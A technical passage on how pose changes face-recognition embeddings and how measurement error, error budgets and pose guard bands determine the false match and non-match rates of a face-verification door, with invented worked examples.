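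If the pictures cover several poses, a measurement of how much a person's embeddings vary combines the scatter within each pose with the shift between poses. Öztürk and Marcel (2026) trained 180 networks for *Quantifying Training Membership Information in the Hyperspherical Embedding Geometry of Face Recognition Models* and measured how similar each person's embeddings were to one another. For the same 500 people, adding profile pictures to frontal ones lowered the average similarity by 2.27 standard deviations, averaged over all the networks. The drop might mean that profile embeddings scatter widely, or that they form a tight group some distance from the frontal ones.

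They also found that people in the training data tend to have tighter groups of embeddings than new people. When the training data contained 100,000 people, the best of their four measures ranked one of them above a new person in 64% to 73% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. A developer who tests repeatability on people from the training data will therefore probably underestimate the scatter for Maria.

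*Dropout* estimates measurement error from a single picture. The software switches off a random selection of the network's units, computes the embedding, and repeats this perhaps 50 times with different selections. The spread of the results shows how much the embedding depends on particular units. But all 50 runs use the same picture, so the spread does not show how much the embedding would differ with another photograph, or reveal a shift that the pose causes in every run.

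A network can also output a variance v alongside each predicted value m. In training, it then minimises a quantity such as

(x − m)² / (2v) + ½ ln v

where x is the target value. A small v makes errors expensive, while a large v increases the second term. For a given kind of picture, the best v is the average squared error. Shukla and colleagues point out that nobody supplies the correct variance during training, so the network can settle on poor values. This risk is probably greatest for steep poses, which are rare in training data. Even a correct variance gives only the size of the expected error, not its direction, so nobody can use it to correct a shift.

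Errors in different coordinates may also be correlated. Shukla and colleagues found, in work on bodies, that treating neighbouring surface points as independent underestimated the variance of a joint position by a factor of 5 to 13. Anyone analysing face embeddings should check whether the coordinates are independent before assuming that they are.

### Separating shift from scatter at each pose

A test based on repeated captures can separate the two if it covers several people and includes several pictures of each person at each pose. The following procedure carries the usual analysis of repeated measurements over to embeddings:

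1. Divide the poses into intervals, with left and right turns and upward and downward tilts kept separate. Measure the pose with an instrument other than the door's own pose estimator, whose errors would put some pictures in the wrong interval.
2. Photograph people from outside the training data several times in each interval, on different days, with the door's camera and lighting.
3. Record failures to acquire for each interval. They remove the most difficult pictures and make the remaining scatter look smaller.
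4. Calculate average match scores for each person and each pair of people, then average over people, so that someone with many pictures does not dominate.

The calculation needs no coordinates. Let G₀ be the average score between different frontal pictures of one person, Gₚ the same for different pictures in pose interval p, and G₀ₚ the average between that person's frontal and turned pictures. Let I₀, Iₚ and I₀ₚ be the corresponding averages for pairs of different people. If all embeddings have length one and the random errors are independent, then:

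scatter² = 1 − Gₚ

shift² = G₀ + Gₚ − 2G₀ₚ

common shift² = I₀ + Iₚ − 2I₀ₚ

The scatter is the typical distance of one person's embeddings from their average at that pose. The shift is the distance between a person's frontal and turned averages, and the common shift is the part that everyone shares. The second formula follows from the squared distance between two points a and b, which is a · a + b · b − 2a · b. The third formula applies the same idea to pairs of different people, so the parts of the shift specific to each person cancel on average.

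For example, suppose G₀ = 0.90, Gₚ = 0.80, G₀ₚ = 0.60, I₀ = 0.02, Iₚ = 0.20 and I₀ₚ = 0.02. The squared scatter is then 0.20 and the squared shift is 0.50, with 0.18 of the shift common to everyone and 0.32 specific to each person. Averaging many frames would reduce only the scatter. Subtracting one fixed correction from every embedding of a turned face would remove the common 0.18. Handling the remaining 0.32 would require either a correction that depends on the individual picture or a reference of each person at that angle.

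The example also shows why each person's pictures must be analyzed separately. If a tester pooled everyone's turned pictures and measured their spread around one overall average, the result would be about 1 − Iₚ = 0.80. Only 0.20 of that is random error, and most of it is the difference between people, which recognition depends on.

*Method to Evaluate Pose Variability in Automatic Face Recognition Performance*, by Asfaw, Scott and colleagues, describes an older experiment with a similar design. They photographed 22 people at angles up to 20 degrees in steps of 5, separately for yaw, pitch and roll, and set the angles with a protractor, a laser pointer and a cap with a vertical wire. They tested three commercial programs from 2006 to 2008 and grouped same-person scores by the difference in pose. Yaw and pitch raised error rates much more than roll did.

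But they grouped a pair at 0 and 10 degrees with one at 5 and 15, which hides any effect of distance from frontal. They also estimated statistical uncertainty by repeatedly drawing random samples of scores. Scores from one person tend to resemble each other, and an average group contained 121 scores from only 22 people, so this method probably made the results look more certain than they were.

They also took all their pictures in one session, a weakness that testing on different days avoids. The procedure still cannot detect an error that affects frontal and turned pictures equally. For instance, if the door's lens is slightly out of focus, it may shift all of Maria's embeddings in the same direction, leaving the difference between her frontal and turned averages unchanged. The tester can detect this error only by comparing the door's pictures with Maria's stored reference from another camera.

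## Propagating measurement error to the match score

An error in an embedding changes the access decision only if it moves the match score across the threshold. When the errors are small, a short formula gives the spread they cause in the score. Errors from a head turn are often too large for this formula, and even if we knew the spread exactly, we could not tell from it whether the two pictures show the same person.

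### A formula for small errors

Let x be the embedding of the probe and y that of the reference, both of length one, so that the match score is s = x · y. Suppose that errors change x by δx and y by δy. Multiplying out the new score gives:

(x + δx) · (y + δy) = x · y + y · δx + x · δy + δx · δy

The last term is a product of two small errors, so a *first-order* approximation leaves it out. The change in the score is then y · δx + x · δy. If the errors average zero and those in one picture are independent of those in the other, the variances (squared standard deviations) of the two terms add up:

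Var(s) ≈ yᵀ Σₓ y + xᵀ Σᵧ x

Here Σₓ is the *covariance matrix* of the probe's errors, a table with one row and one column for each coordinate. The diagonal contains the variance of each coordinate's error, and the other entries show how strongly the errors of two coordinates vary together. Σᵧ is the same table for the reference. The term yᵀ Σₓ y is the sum of all the entries of Σₓ, each multiplied by the two coordinates of y that match its row and column.

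If the coordinates also err independently of one another, only the diagonal remains:

Var(s) ≈ Σ yᵢ² σ²(xᵢ) + Σ xᵢ² σ²(yᵢ)

Suppose that each of the probe's 512 coordinates has a standard deviation of 0.01 and the reference has no error. If the coordinate errors are uncorrelated, the score also has a standard deviation of 0.01, because the squares of the reference's coordinates, y, add up to one. But correlated errors of the same size could give the score a standard deviation anywhere from zero to about 0.2 for a pair that scores 0.5.

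The errors in an embedding's coordinates must be somewhat correlated, because every embedding is scaled to length one. If the errors are equally large in all directions that preserve the length, the diagonal formula overstates the standard deviation of the score by about 40% at a score of 0.70 and by 7% at 0.35. A head turn can move many coordinates at once, so it may instead make the formula understate the standard deviation, as correlated errors did in the body models of Shukla and colleagues.

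The formula also leaves out bias. If a pose shifts the probe's embedding by b in every picture, the score changes by y · b and the variance stays the same.

Reference errors vary randomly across the people enrolled in the system, but Maria's reference is the same picture every morning. The error in her reference is therefore a fixed offset, and only the term yᵀ Σₓ y contributes to the scatter of her scores.

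Sometimes both pictures share an error. Suppose that a company's doors each took their own reference pictures, and that some of the lenses are slightly out of focus. Across the doors, the errors of probe and reference then vary together, and the formula needs a third term:

Var(s) ≈ yᵀ Σₓ y + xᵀ Σᵧ x + 2 yᵀ C x

The matrix C contains the covariances between the probe's errors and the reference's. If the errors in each picture alone would give the score a standard deviation of 0.03, the combined standard deviation is 0.042 when the errors are independent and 0.06 when their effects on the score are perfectly correlated. It can also be zero, because an error that rotates both embeddings in the same way leaves the angle between them, and therefore the score, unchanged.

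### Where the formula fails

The first-order formula treats the score as a straight-line function of the errors. Wang and Iyer (2005), in *On Higher Order Corrections for Propagating Uncertainties*, explain that the GUM recommends this approach and suggests adding second-order terms where it is inadequate. They derived formulas for those terms and supplied a program to calculate them. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology has since drafted an amendment to the GUM, *Evaluation of measurement data* (2025), which requires higher-order terms in the estimated result as well as in its uncertainty when the curvature is significant.

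With embeddings, the estimated match score can be wrong by more than its calculated uncertainty. Suppose each of the probe's 512 coordinates has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.02, and the software then rescales the embedding to length one. For a pair that would score 0.70 without errors, the first-order formula gives a standard deviation of at most 0.02 and no change in the average. But the 512 errors together form a vector about 0.45 long, almost perpendicular to the true embedding. Rescaling then shrinks the component along the true embedding, which lowers the average score to about 0.64.

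A curved response to pose causes a similar failure. Suppose the score falls with yaw θ (in degrees) as 0.70 − 0.0001 θ², and people's yaw varies around zero with a standard deviation of 20 degrees. The curve is flat at zero yaw, so the first-order formula gives a standard deviation of zero for the scores. In fact the scores average 0.66 and have a standard deviation of 0.057. None is above 0.70, so their distribution is far from a bell curve.

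The approximation discards the product δx · δy, which can be the entire effect. In the toy model, two strangers in profile have a score of k², which comes entirely from the pose part k p that both embeddings share. The first-order change in their score is zero because p is perpendicular to both identity parts.

Simulation avoids these problems. An older supplement to the GUM, JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), describes the *Monte Carlo* method, in which a computer draws the inputs at random from their distributions, calculates the result each time, and so obtains a whole distribution of results. For match scores at one head angle, a tester could proceed as follows:

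1. Photograph each person several times for the reference and several times at the chosen angle, and compute all the embeddings.
2. Draw a person at random, then one of that person's references and one of their probes. If the two pictures could share an error, draw both from the same door.
3. Calculate the match score, and repeat the draw many thousands of times.
4. Record the average, the spread and the share of scores below the threshold.

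Drawing whole embeddings preserves the correlations between coordinates, and the tester doesn't have to assume a bell curve. The tester gets impostor scores the same way, using pairs of different people. However, 100,000 draws from 20 pictures contain no more information than the 20 pictures, so the simulation cannot reveal a rare failure that the camera never recorded. A tester with few pictures can fit a distribution and draw from that, but the rare low scores then depend on the distribution's chosen shape.

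### From dropout to a confidence value

Huber, Terhörst and colleagues (2022), in *Stating Comparison Score Uncertainty and Verification Decision Confidence Towards Transparent Face Recognition*, applied first-order propagation to single face comparisons. They wanted a system to report the uncertainty of each score and its confidence in each decision, for example when a court has to rely on the result. Their method works with an existing network and needs no further training:

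1. The network computes the ordinary embedding of each picture.
2. It processes each picture another 100 times with dropout. The standard deviation of each coordinate over these runs serves as its uncertainty.
3. The diagonal formula converts the uncertainties of both embeddings into u, the uncertainty of the match score.
4. A smooth curve replaces the abrupt change from rejection to acceptance at the threshold d:

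h(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(s − d)))

5. Propagating u through this curve and subtracting the result from 1 gives the *decision confidence*:

confidence = 1 − α h(s) (1 − h(s)) u

The factor in front of u is the slope of the curve, which is steepest at the threshold, so confidence is lowest for an uncertain score close to it. The constant α sets how sharply the curve rises. The version printed in the paper does not square the derivatives inside the square root. This is presumably a misprint, since embedding coordinates can be negative and the printed sum could then be negative too.

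The confidence value can rank decisions by reliability, which is what Huber and colleagues tested, but it is not the probability that a decision is right. With α = 5 and u = 0.05, it is 0.97 for a score of 0.70 and still 0.94 for a score exactly at the threshold of 0.35, where the smallest change could reverse the decision.

The experiments used three networks, ArcFace, CurricularFace and MagFace, which share the same design and training data but differ in training method. The pictures came from Adience, which has about 26,000 images of more than 2,000 people, and XQLFW, which includes artificially degraded pictures. The threshold gave an FMR of 0.1%. An *error-against-reject curve* shows how the FNMR of the remaining comparisons changes as the tester discards the most doubtful ones first. If the measure of doubt is useful, the FNMR falls as the discarded share grows.

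Discarding the comparisons with the most uncertain scores lowered the FNMR for all three networks on both collections. In some cases, a simpler rule, discarding pairs by the lower of the two pictures' MagFace quality values, worked better. Huber and colleagues argue that their measure has the advantage of taking both pictures into account.

Huber and colleagues compared the decision confidence with a simpler measure that needs no dropout, the distance of the score from the threshold, |s − d|. The decision confidence did slightly better on Adience and clearly better on XQLFW. They set α to 2 for ArcFace and 5 for the other networks, and other values changed the curves. They mention no separate data for choosing α, so the advantage may be smaller on new images. Some curves rose again after a large share of comparisons had been removed, which they attribute to the uneven distribution of genuine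 and impostor scores around the threshold.

The experiment does not show how well the method handles a turned head. Adience contains varied poses, but the results are not broken down by angle. Also, a shift that the turn causes in all 100 runs does not increase u.

### Methods from 2026

*A Step Forward Towards Trustworthy Risk-Aware Facial Retrieval (RA-FR)* (2026) still uses dropout to search face collections, alongside a faster method that predicts a variance in a single pass. The paper notes that neither uncertainty score provides a statistical guarantee, and adds a separate step to control the risk of error.

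The most complete propagation comes from voice recognition. Li and Lee (2026), in *A Unified Uncertainty-Aware Back-End for Speaker Verification*, carry the estimated variances of each recording's embedding through three steps: calculating the cosine score, adjusting it by comparing both recordings with those of other speakers, and converting the result to a common scale. On the hardest of their three tests, the equal error rate fell from 1.69% to 1.63% with one network and from 1.49% to 1.39% with another, compared with the same steps without variances. These gains are small and may not carry over to turned faces. The method also produces an improved score for each pair without estimating that score's uncertainty. In the first step, greater uncertainty raises a positive score because the variances reduce the lengths in the denominator.

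*Mixed-Prior Decision Risk for Calibrated Uncertainty Estimation in Open-Set Recognition* (Erlygin, Proskura and Zaytsev, 2026) studied how to find the wrong decisions in a one-to-many face search. It scored each measure of uncertainty on a scale where 0 is equivalent to discarding decisions at random and 1 means discarding all the errors first. The table shows the results on IJB-C, a collection of faces photographed under uncontrolled conditions, at three false positive identification rates (FPIR).

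| Measure of doubt | FPIR 5% | FPIR 10% | FPIR 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty of the probe's embedding | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| Distance of the score from the threshold | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Their combined risk measure | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.91 |

Distance from the threshold alone was much better at finding errors than image uncertainty alone. The combined measure estimates the probability of each kind of error, given whether the system accepted or rejected the probe. Its advantage over distance alone was small at an FPIR of 5%, and access control at a door would require a far lower FPIR.

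Erlygin and colleagues also note that a badly corrupted picture of an enrolled person can have an embedding so far from all the references that the model wrongly rejects the person with near certainty. They therefore add a penalty for rejected pictures with very uncertain embeddings, but it improved the rating by no more than 0.01 on IJB-C.

### Four quantities with similar names

These methods are hard to compare partly because they use similar names for different quantities. The values in this table are invented and refer to an attempt by Maria with her head turned 30 degrees.

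| Quantity | What it describes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Match score | Similarity of one probe to one reference | 0.58 |
| Score uncertainty | Spread of the scores that repeated pictures of the same pair of faces would give | 0.06 |
| Confidence in one decision | Probability that this acceptance or rejection is right | 99.9% |
| Error rate | Share of wrong decisions among many comparisons of a stated kind | FNMR of 1.1% |

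*A Rapid Test for Accuracy and Bias of Face Recognition Technology* (2025), which tested services from Amazon, Tencent and three other companies, reports that commercial services give each pair of faces a "confidence score". This is a similarity score until someone has checked it against known pairs, though a buyer could easily take a value of 0.99 to mean that one match in a hundred is wrong.

Even a careful conversion from score to probability may not be accurate for everyone. Brown and Russell (2026), in *Adaptive Calibration for Fair and Performant Facial Recognition*, applied one conversion curve to faces from four ethnic groups. The curve overestimated the probability that a match between Asian faces was correct and underestimated it for Caucasian faces. They therefore calculate the probability from the score and the midpoint of the two embeddings, which locates the pair among other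 faces. On the same collection, at an FMR of 0.1%, two variants of their method raised the share of genuine pairs accepted by an ArcFace network from 61.7% to 63.7% and 64.9%, while a third lowered it to 60.7%. They did not study pose, but turning the head also moves embeddings to a different region, so one conversion curve may not suit all head angles either.

Even when the FMR and FNMR are fixed, confidence in a decision also depends on the share of attempts that come from impostors. Suppose a system with an FMR of 0.1% and an FNMR of 1.1% handles 10,000 attempts at a door. If half come from impostors, the system accepts about 4,945 rightful users and 5 impostors, so roughly one acceptance in a thousand is wrong. If only ten come from impostors, about one acceptance in a million is wrong, but the system rejects about 110 rightful users and ten impostors, so more than 90% of its rejections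 are wrong.

### From the spread of scores to an error rate

The next example, also invented, shows how a change in scores with pose becomes a change in the FNMR. Suppose that the threshold is 0.35 and that the scores of genuine pairs follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) at each head angle. If the mean is m and the standard deviation σ, the FNMR is the part of the curve below the threshold:

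FNMR = Φ((0.35 − m) / σ)

The function Φ gives the share of a normal distribution that lies below a value, measured in standard deviations from the mean.

| Yaw | Mean score | Standard deviation | Threshold below the mean by | FNMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.70 | 0.08 | 4.4 standard deviations | 0.0006% |
| 30° | 0.58 | 0.10 | 2.3 standard deviations | 1.1% |
| 45° | 0.46 | 0.11 | 1.0 standard deviation | 15.9% |

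Between 0 and 30 degrees, the mean falls by only 0.12, but the FNMR rises by a factor of more than 1,700. Greater scatter contributes to the rise. If the standard deviation had stayed at 0.08, the FNMR would have been 0.2% at 30 degrees and 8.5% at 45. An FNMR for the whole door would also have to account for how often people present each angle.

The FNMR for 0 degrees is the least reliable figure, because it depends entirely on the tail of an assumed distribution. If the software misplaces the landmarks in one frontal picture in a thousand and the score then falls below the threshold, the FNMR is at least 0.1%, more than 160 times the value in the table, even though the standard deviation would hardly change.

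The assumption matters at 30 degrees too. Suppose 3% of these pictures have misplaced landmarks and score about 0.15, while the rest average 0.593 with a standard deviation of 0.066. The scores as a whole still have a mean of about 0.58 and a standard deviation of about 0.10, but the FNMR is 3.0% instead of 1.1%. A tester should therefore count the scores below the threshold directly wherever there are enough of them.

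The standard deviations in the table are also larger than the uncertainty of one person's score, because they include differences between people. At 30 degrees, a standard deviation of 0.10 could result from 0.08 between people's average scores and 0.06 between pictures of the same person, since 0.08² + 0.06² = 0.10². The population's FNMR is 1.1%, but the door would then reject someone with an average score of 0.58 about once in 16,000 attempts and someone with an average of 0.42 about once in eight, even though both have a score uncertainty of 0.06.

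### Confident wrong matches

Suppose an impostor who resembles Maria scores 0.55 against her reference, with an uncertainty of 0.03. The score is more than six standard deviations above the threshold, so ten more pictures of the impostor would almost certainly all be accepted. The low uncertainty means the similarity is repeatable, and a strong resemblance between two people is just as repeatable as the similarity between two pictures of one person. Measuring the score more precisely would not have distinguished the identical twins in the German studio test.

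Bultygov, Seliutin and colleagues (2026), in *DenseFace*, found evidence of this difference when they tried to reduce false matches in some ethnic groups. They could identify the groups whose members were harder for the network to tell apart from the spacing between different people's embeddings, but not from the spread of each person's own embeddings, which was much the same in all groups. Their method therefore finds the 128 closest embeddings in a collection of 54,000 other people and measures how tightly they are packed. Of two pairs with the same cosine similarity, the one in the more crowded region receives the lower score. This could help with turned heads if the embeddings of strangers in profile crowd together, but Bultygov and colleagues did not test it.

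Poor pictures can also produce false matches. *Contamination at the Operating Point* (2026) describes a search for people who appear both in a network's training data and in IJB-C. Human reviewers checked a sample of the matches and confirmed about the same share at all scores from 0.55 to 1.00, so a match at 0.90 was not materially more reliable than one at 0.60. The sample was small, with 40 confirmed matches. Of all the matches, 34.5% involved a training record without a recognisable face, such as a blank or badly blurred picture, compared with a base rate of 3.3%. Many of the weakest matches came from a few such records, each resembling many different people.

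Dropout might expose some of these pictures if their embeddings change a lot from run to run. But a blank picture could give nearly the same embedding every time, and its score uncertainty would be low. A separate check that the picture contains a usable face would catch the blank picture but not the twin.

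## Error budgets and the range of poses in which the system fails

A face verification system can meet a limit on its overall error rate and still reject one in six authorized users who turn their heads 45 degrees. To state the angles at which the system works, its owner needs an error limit for each angle and a margin for errors in the measured angle. An *error budget*, which lists each source of error, its contribution, and a limit on the total, can provide both.

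Engineers use the term "error budget" for two different calculations. A metrological budget combines the uncertainties in one measured quantity, such as the yaw of a person's head. A risk budget divides an allowed failure probability among the conditions in which failures occur, such as frontal and turned faces.

### Adding up the uncertainties in one measurement

Suppose that a program estimates Maria's yaw and that three sources of error affect the estimate. All the values are invented.

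| Source of error | Standard deviation | Largest plausible error |
|---|---|---|
| Scatter from picture to picture | 2.0° | 6° |
| Offset of the program's zero at this door | 1.7° | 3° |
| Difference between her face and an average face | 1.4° | 4° |
| Combined | 3.0° | 13° |

The combined standard deviation is a *root-sum-square*. It adds the squares and takes the root:

u = √(u₁² + u₂² + u₃²) = √(4 + 3 + 2) = 3

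*Worst-case addition* adds the largest errors as if they all occurred at once and in the same direction. The result, 13 degrees, will hardly ever occur, but it is valid however the errors are related. Such limits can be very wide. *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (2026) proves a limit of 21.8 degrees on the rotation error for a slow-vehicle road sign. A margin that large would leave a face verification system little more than frontal pictures.

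The root-sum-square is correct only if the errors are uncorrelated. Otherwise, the sum under the root must include a term 2r uᵢuⱼ for each pair of sources, where r is the correlation between their errors. If all three errors were perfectly correlated (r = 1), the standard deviation would be 2.0 + 1.7 + 1.4, or 5.1 degrees. The errors could be partly correlated if a misplaced landmark contributes to more than one of them.

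The closest published error budget for faces is by Betta and colleagues, who measured facial landmarks with pairs of cameras. They combined the uncertainties from brightness, defocus, motion blur, head angle and the landmark model by root-sum-square to obtain the uncertainty of a match score. They treated these sources as uncorrelated and report that experiments supported this. However, they simulated the blur, so their data could hardly show whether people who turn their heads also tend to move. The pair of cameras directly in front of the face had the lowest uncertainty for brightness, defocus and blur, but the highest for head angle.

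Results from Zappa and colleagues can be used to check the assumption that errors are independent. They combined three camera pairs, which individually identified people correctly 96.2%, 93.4% and 92.5% of the time. The frontal pair's answer stood unless the other two pairs agreed on someone else. If the pairs made errors independently, the combined error rate would be 0.52%, but the measured rate was 1.1%. Correlated errors are a plausible cause, since all three pairs photographed the same expression at the same moment. But the difference may be chance, because 1.1% is only five errors in 468 trials and the calculation predicted two or three.

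Both studies tested the identification of one person among many stored ones, and neither set a range of acceptable head poses. No published error budget seems to set such a range for face verification at a door. The closest methods come from vehicles and aircraft.

### Dividing an allowed failure rate among conditions

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose a risk budget for certifying AI systems. They object that laws such as the EU's AI Act require developers to demonstrate safety without stating an acceptable failure rate. In their framework, an authority sets the acceptable failure probability δ and the range of inputs to which it applies. The developer then has to show by random sampling that the system's failure probability does not exceed δ.

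Their example is a car's emergency braking system, whose camera has to detect pedestrians. The risk budget for k conditions is:

P(total) ≈ ω₁ P(failure | ε₁) + … + ωₖ P(failure | εₖ) ≤ δ

Here εᵢ is a condition, such as glare, and ωᵢ is its *exposure weight*, an estimate of how often the car encounters it. Scratches on the lens cause many failures but are rare, so they have a small weight. Sensor noise is always present, so it has a weight of 1. The authority can give each condition its own limit δᵢ, as long as the weighted sum of these limits stays within δ.

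These conditions can overlap, as when a car with a scratched lens encounters glare, and the formula omits failures that occur only when conditions combine. The sum is exact if every attempt falls into exactly one condition and the weights add up to one, as is the case with intervals of head angle.

To estimate each failure probability, the method works as follows:

1. It alters a picture at random many times and records the network's highest score for a wrong answer each time.
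2. It checks whether these scores follow a normal distribution, and transforms them if they do not.
3. It calculates what part of the distribution lies beyond a set threshold.
4. It averages the results over many pictures and adds a margin for sampling error.

The answer therefore depends on the tail of a fitted curve, as the invented FNMR for frontal faces does. In one check on text with random typing errors, the method estimated a probability of 94.44%, where an exhaustive count gave 94.61%. The difference of 0.17 percentage points is small, but it is 1.7 million times the failure limit in the braking example, which is one in a billion. That limit is also a rate per hour, whereas the method estimates a probability per altered picture. Levy and Perl present the example as a proof of concept, without measured failure rates.

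A budget is also different from a measured failure rate. *Anytime-Valid Sequential Verification for Sensing-Efficient Robot Navigation under Perception Uncertainty* (2026) describes a robot that ran through 108 scenarios with error budgets of 1%, 2%, 5% and 10%. It had no collisions at any setting. According to the paper, the budget is an upper bound that depends on the model's assumptions, and 108 runs without a collision do not confirm those assumptions.

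### From perception errors to collisions

An error in one component does not always cause harm. If an automated car fails to notice a faster car ahead, for example, nothing happens. Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022), in *MTBF Model for AVs*, therefore calculate the rate of collisions, λ, from two kinds of perception error:

λ = λ₁ p₁ + λ₂ p₂

The rate λ₁ covers errors that exaggerate a danger, such as false alarms, and λ₂ covers errors that understate it, such as missed vehicles. Each p is the probability of being in a traffic situation where the corresponding type of error leads to a collision. The mean time between failures (MTBF) in the title is 1/λ.

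The motorway analysis considered only missed vehicles and split driving time by speed. The share of time at each speed comes from 150 hours of drone recordings in Germany.

| Speed | Share of driving time | Share of that time in a dangerous situation | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80–100 km/h | 23.4% | 30.8% | 7.2% |
| 100–130 km/h | 64.0% | 17.6% | 11.3% |
| 130–180 km/h | 12.6% | 11.5% | 1.4% |

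The products add up to 19.9%, so about one severe miss in five would lead to a collision. Developers can use this figure to turn a collision target into a limit on misses. A target of at most one severe collision in a million hours allows the car at most about five severe misses in that time.

The calculation can also predict a collision rate from measured errors. In 1.4 hours of recordings from another collection, an academic object detector had three severe misses, which lasted 17 frames in total. The model predicted a severe collision about every 25 minutes. Oboril and colleagues counted each frame as a separate error, and counting three misses instead of 17 would lengthen the predicted interval to about 2.4 hours. The same problem arises at a door, where ten frames of Maria with her head turned should count as one attempt.

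The weights are uncertain too. Oboril and colleagues found that the distribution of speeds still changed considerably with each recording they added. They also warn that automated cars may drive differently from the people whose driving supplied the weights. Similarly, people may hold their heads differently at a new door than at the one where someone counted the poses.

### A risk budget for Maria's door

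The table combines the FNMRs from the invented score model with invented shares of rightful users' attempts at each yaw angle.

| Yaw | Share of attempts | FNMR at this yaw | Contribution to total FNMR | Share of all false non-matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0° | 90% | 0.0006% | 0.0005% | 0.1% |
| Near 30° | 8% | 1.1% | 0.086% | 21% |
| Near 45° | 2% | 15.9% | 0.317% | 79% |
| All | 100% | | 0.40% | 100% |

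If people make 1,000 attempts a day, the system wrongly rejects about four, three of them near 45 degrees. Better recognition of frontal faces would barely reduce this number. Halving the share of attempts at 45 degrees, perhaps by moving the camera, would prevent about 40% of the rejections. If a new badge reader made people look to the side, and the share at 45 degrees rose from 2% to 5% at the expense of frontal attempts, the total FNMR would rise to 0.88% without any change in the software.

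Even then, the door would stay below an overall limit of 1%. *Position* (2026), a paper on age estimation, lists several such limits. For example, the EU's Entry/Exit System for border control requires an FNMR below 1% at an FMR of 0.05%. An FNMR of 0.40% would meet the FNMR limit, although Maria's colleagues at 45 degrees face an FNMR 16 times that limit.

The paper also mentions a rule in US digital identity guidelines that no demographic group's error rate may be more than 25% worse than the overall rate. That rule, applied to head angles, would limit the FNMR to 0.50% at each angle, and the door would fail at 30 degrees as well as 45.

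### Where the failure range begins

A *conditional limit* applies to each pose separately, however rare the pose is. The *failure range* is the set of poses in which an error rate exceeds its limit. If the limit on the FNMR is 1%, the FNMR at Maria's door is within the limit at 0 degrees and slightly above it at 30 degrees.

To find the boundary, suppose that the mean score m and the standard deviation σ change in a straight line between these two angles:

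m(θ) = 0.70 − 0.004 θ

σ(θ) = 0.08 + θ/1500

In a normal distribution, 1% of values lie more than 2.326 standard deviations below the mean. The boundary is therefore the angle at which the threshold of 0.35 is exactly that far below the mean score:

0.70 − 0.004 θ − 0.35 = 2.326 (0.08 + θ/1500)

The solution is θ = 29.5 degrees. Drawing the straight line through the FNMRs instead of the means and standard deviations would give 28.0 degrees. The difference is small here because one of the measured angles is very close to the boundary.

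In real data, wide gaps between the measured angles can make the estimated boundary of the failure range seriously inaccurate. In the German studio test, a straight line between the rejection rates for the cameras 15 and 45 degrees below the face crosses 1% at about 17 degrees. But rejection rates usually rise slowly at first and then steeply, so the true boundary is probably at a larger angle.

A conditional limit still averages over people. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that methods based on random failures suit hardware parts but not software, whose failures are systematic and caused by its design. Rejections at a door are also partly systematic, because the same people tend to have low scores every day. In the score model, about one person in twenty has a personal FNMR above 5% at 30 degrees. An owner can set an additional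 limit on how many people may have an FNMR that high.

Once the owner knows the range of poses in which the system fails, they can improve the system or stop using it in that range. Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023), in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, give the example of a program that detects runways for aircraft. Its allowed failure rate was one in 10,000 landing approaches, but a deliberately shortened simulation gave an estimate 58 times as high. They suggest that the developer could retrain the program or switch it on only within two nautical miles of the runway. Similarly, a face verification system at a door could refuse pictures in which the head is turned too far.

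### A guard band for the pose estimate

The door system can only estimate the yaw. If it accepted estimates up to 29.5 degrees, it would accept half of all pictures whose true yaw is exactly 29.5 degrees, and many whose true yaw is larger. The owner therefore sets the limit on the estimate below 29.5 degrees, and the difference is called the *guard band*.

Suppose that the errors in the estimate are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 3 degrees. This corresponds to a mean absolute error of 2.4 degrees, which is about what Vasileiou and colleagues achieved with their slow method when the enrolment picture was nearly frontal. In a normal distribution, 95% of values lie above the point 1.645 standard deviations below the mean. The guard band and the limit are then:

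guard band = 1.645 × 3° = 4.9°

largest accepted estimate = 29.5° − 4.9° = 24.6°

The door now refuses 95% of pictures at a yaw of 29.5 degrees and a larger share at greater yaws. It also refuses about 6% of pictures at 20 degrees, where the FNMR is well within the limit.

The 3 degrees in the metrological budget includes the offset of the program's zero as though it varied randomly. But at any one door the offset is fixed and shifts the whole accepted range. The owner should therefore measure and correct it after installation, which also leaves less scatter for the guard band to cover.

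The 5% is the chance for a single picture, and each further frame gives another chance to pass. If errors were independent across ten frames, keeping the total chance at 5% would require a guard band of 7.7 degrees and a limit of 21.8 degrees. Errors in successive frames are usually correlated, so the right limit probably lies between 21.8 degrees and the single-picture limit of 24.6 degrees.

The scatter can depend on head pose. *HHP-Net* (2021), a pose-estimation program that reports an uncertainty with every angle, gives different uncertainties for different poses. The guard band should be based on the scatter near the boundary. If the standard deviation is 2 degrees for frontal faces but 4 degrees near 30 degrees, the limit should be 22.9 degrees. The boundary also needs its own margin because it is estimated from a limited number of test pictures.

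### What refused pictures cost

The table shows two versions of Maria's door, one that compares every picture and one that refuses pictures with an estimated yaw above 24.6 degrees. Each person gets one attempt.

| | Compares every picture | Refuses estimates above 24.6° |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures refused | 0% | 9.7% |
| FNMR of the remaining pictures | 0.40% | 0.004% |
| Rightful users turned away | 0.40% | 9.7% |

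The FNMR falls by a factor of about 100, but 24 times as many rightful users are turned away. About 96% of the refused pictures would have matched, so an error budget for the door has to include refusals.

A prompt can recover many of these attempts, but about 96% of the refused users would have to respond with an acceptable picture for the system to reject as few people as it did without the limit. The system could instead compare every picture and show the prompt only when the comparison fails. This is more convenient for authorized users, but it also lets impostors try at any angle, so the main argument for refusing turned faces is the risk of false matches.

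### Impostors can choose their pose

Weighting by frequency suits rightful users because they have no reason to look for the pose in which the door fails most often. An impostor does. Suppose that a company enrolled its employees from several angles and that this left the FMR at 0.01% up to 30 degrees but raised it to 1% at 45. With the employees' exposure weights, the average FMR is:

0.90 × 0.01% + 0.08 × 0.01% + 0.02 × 1% ≈ 0.03%

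An impostor who always turns his head 45 degrees has a 1% chance of entering, more than 30 times the average. He can do this without a mask or photograph if he knows something about the system or has the patience to try different angles.

The FMR therefore needs a limit that holds at every accepted pose:

FMR(p) ≤ limit for every pose p that the door accepts

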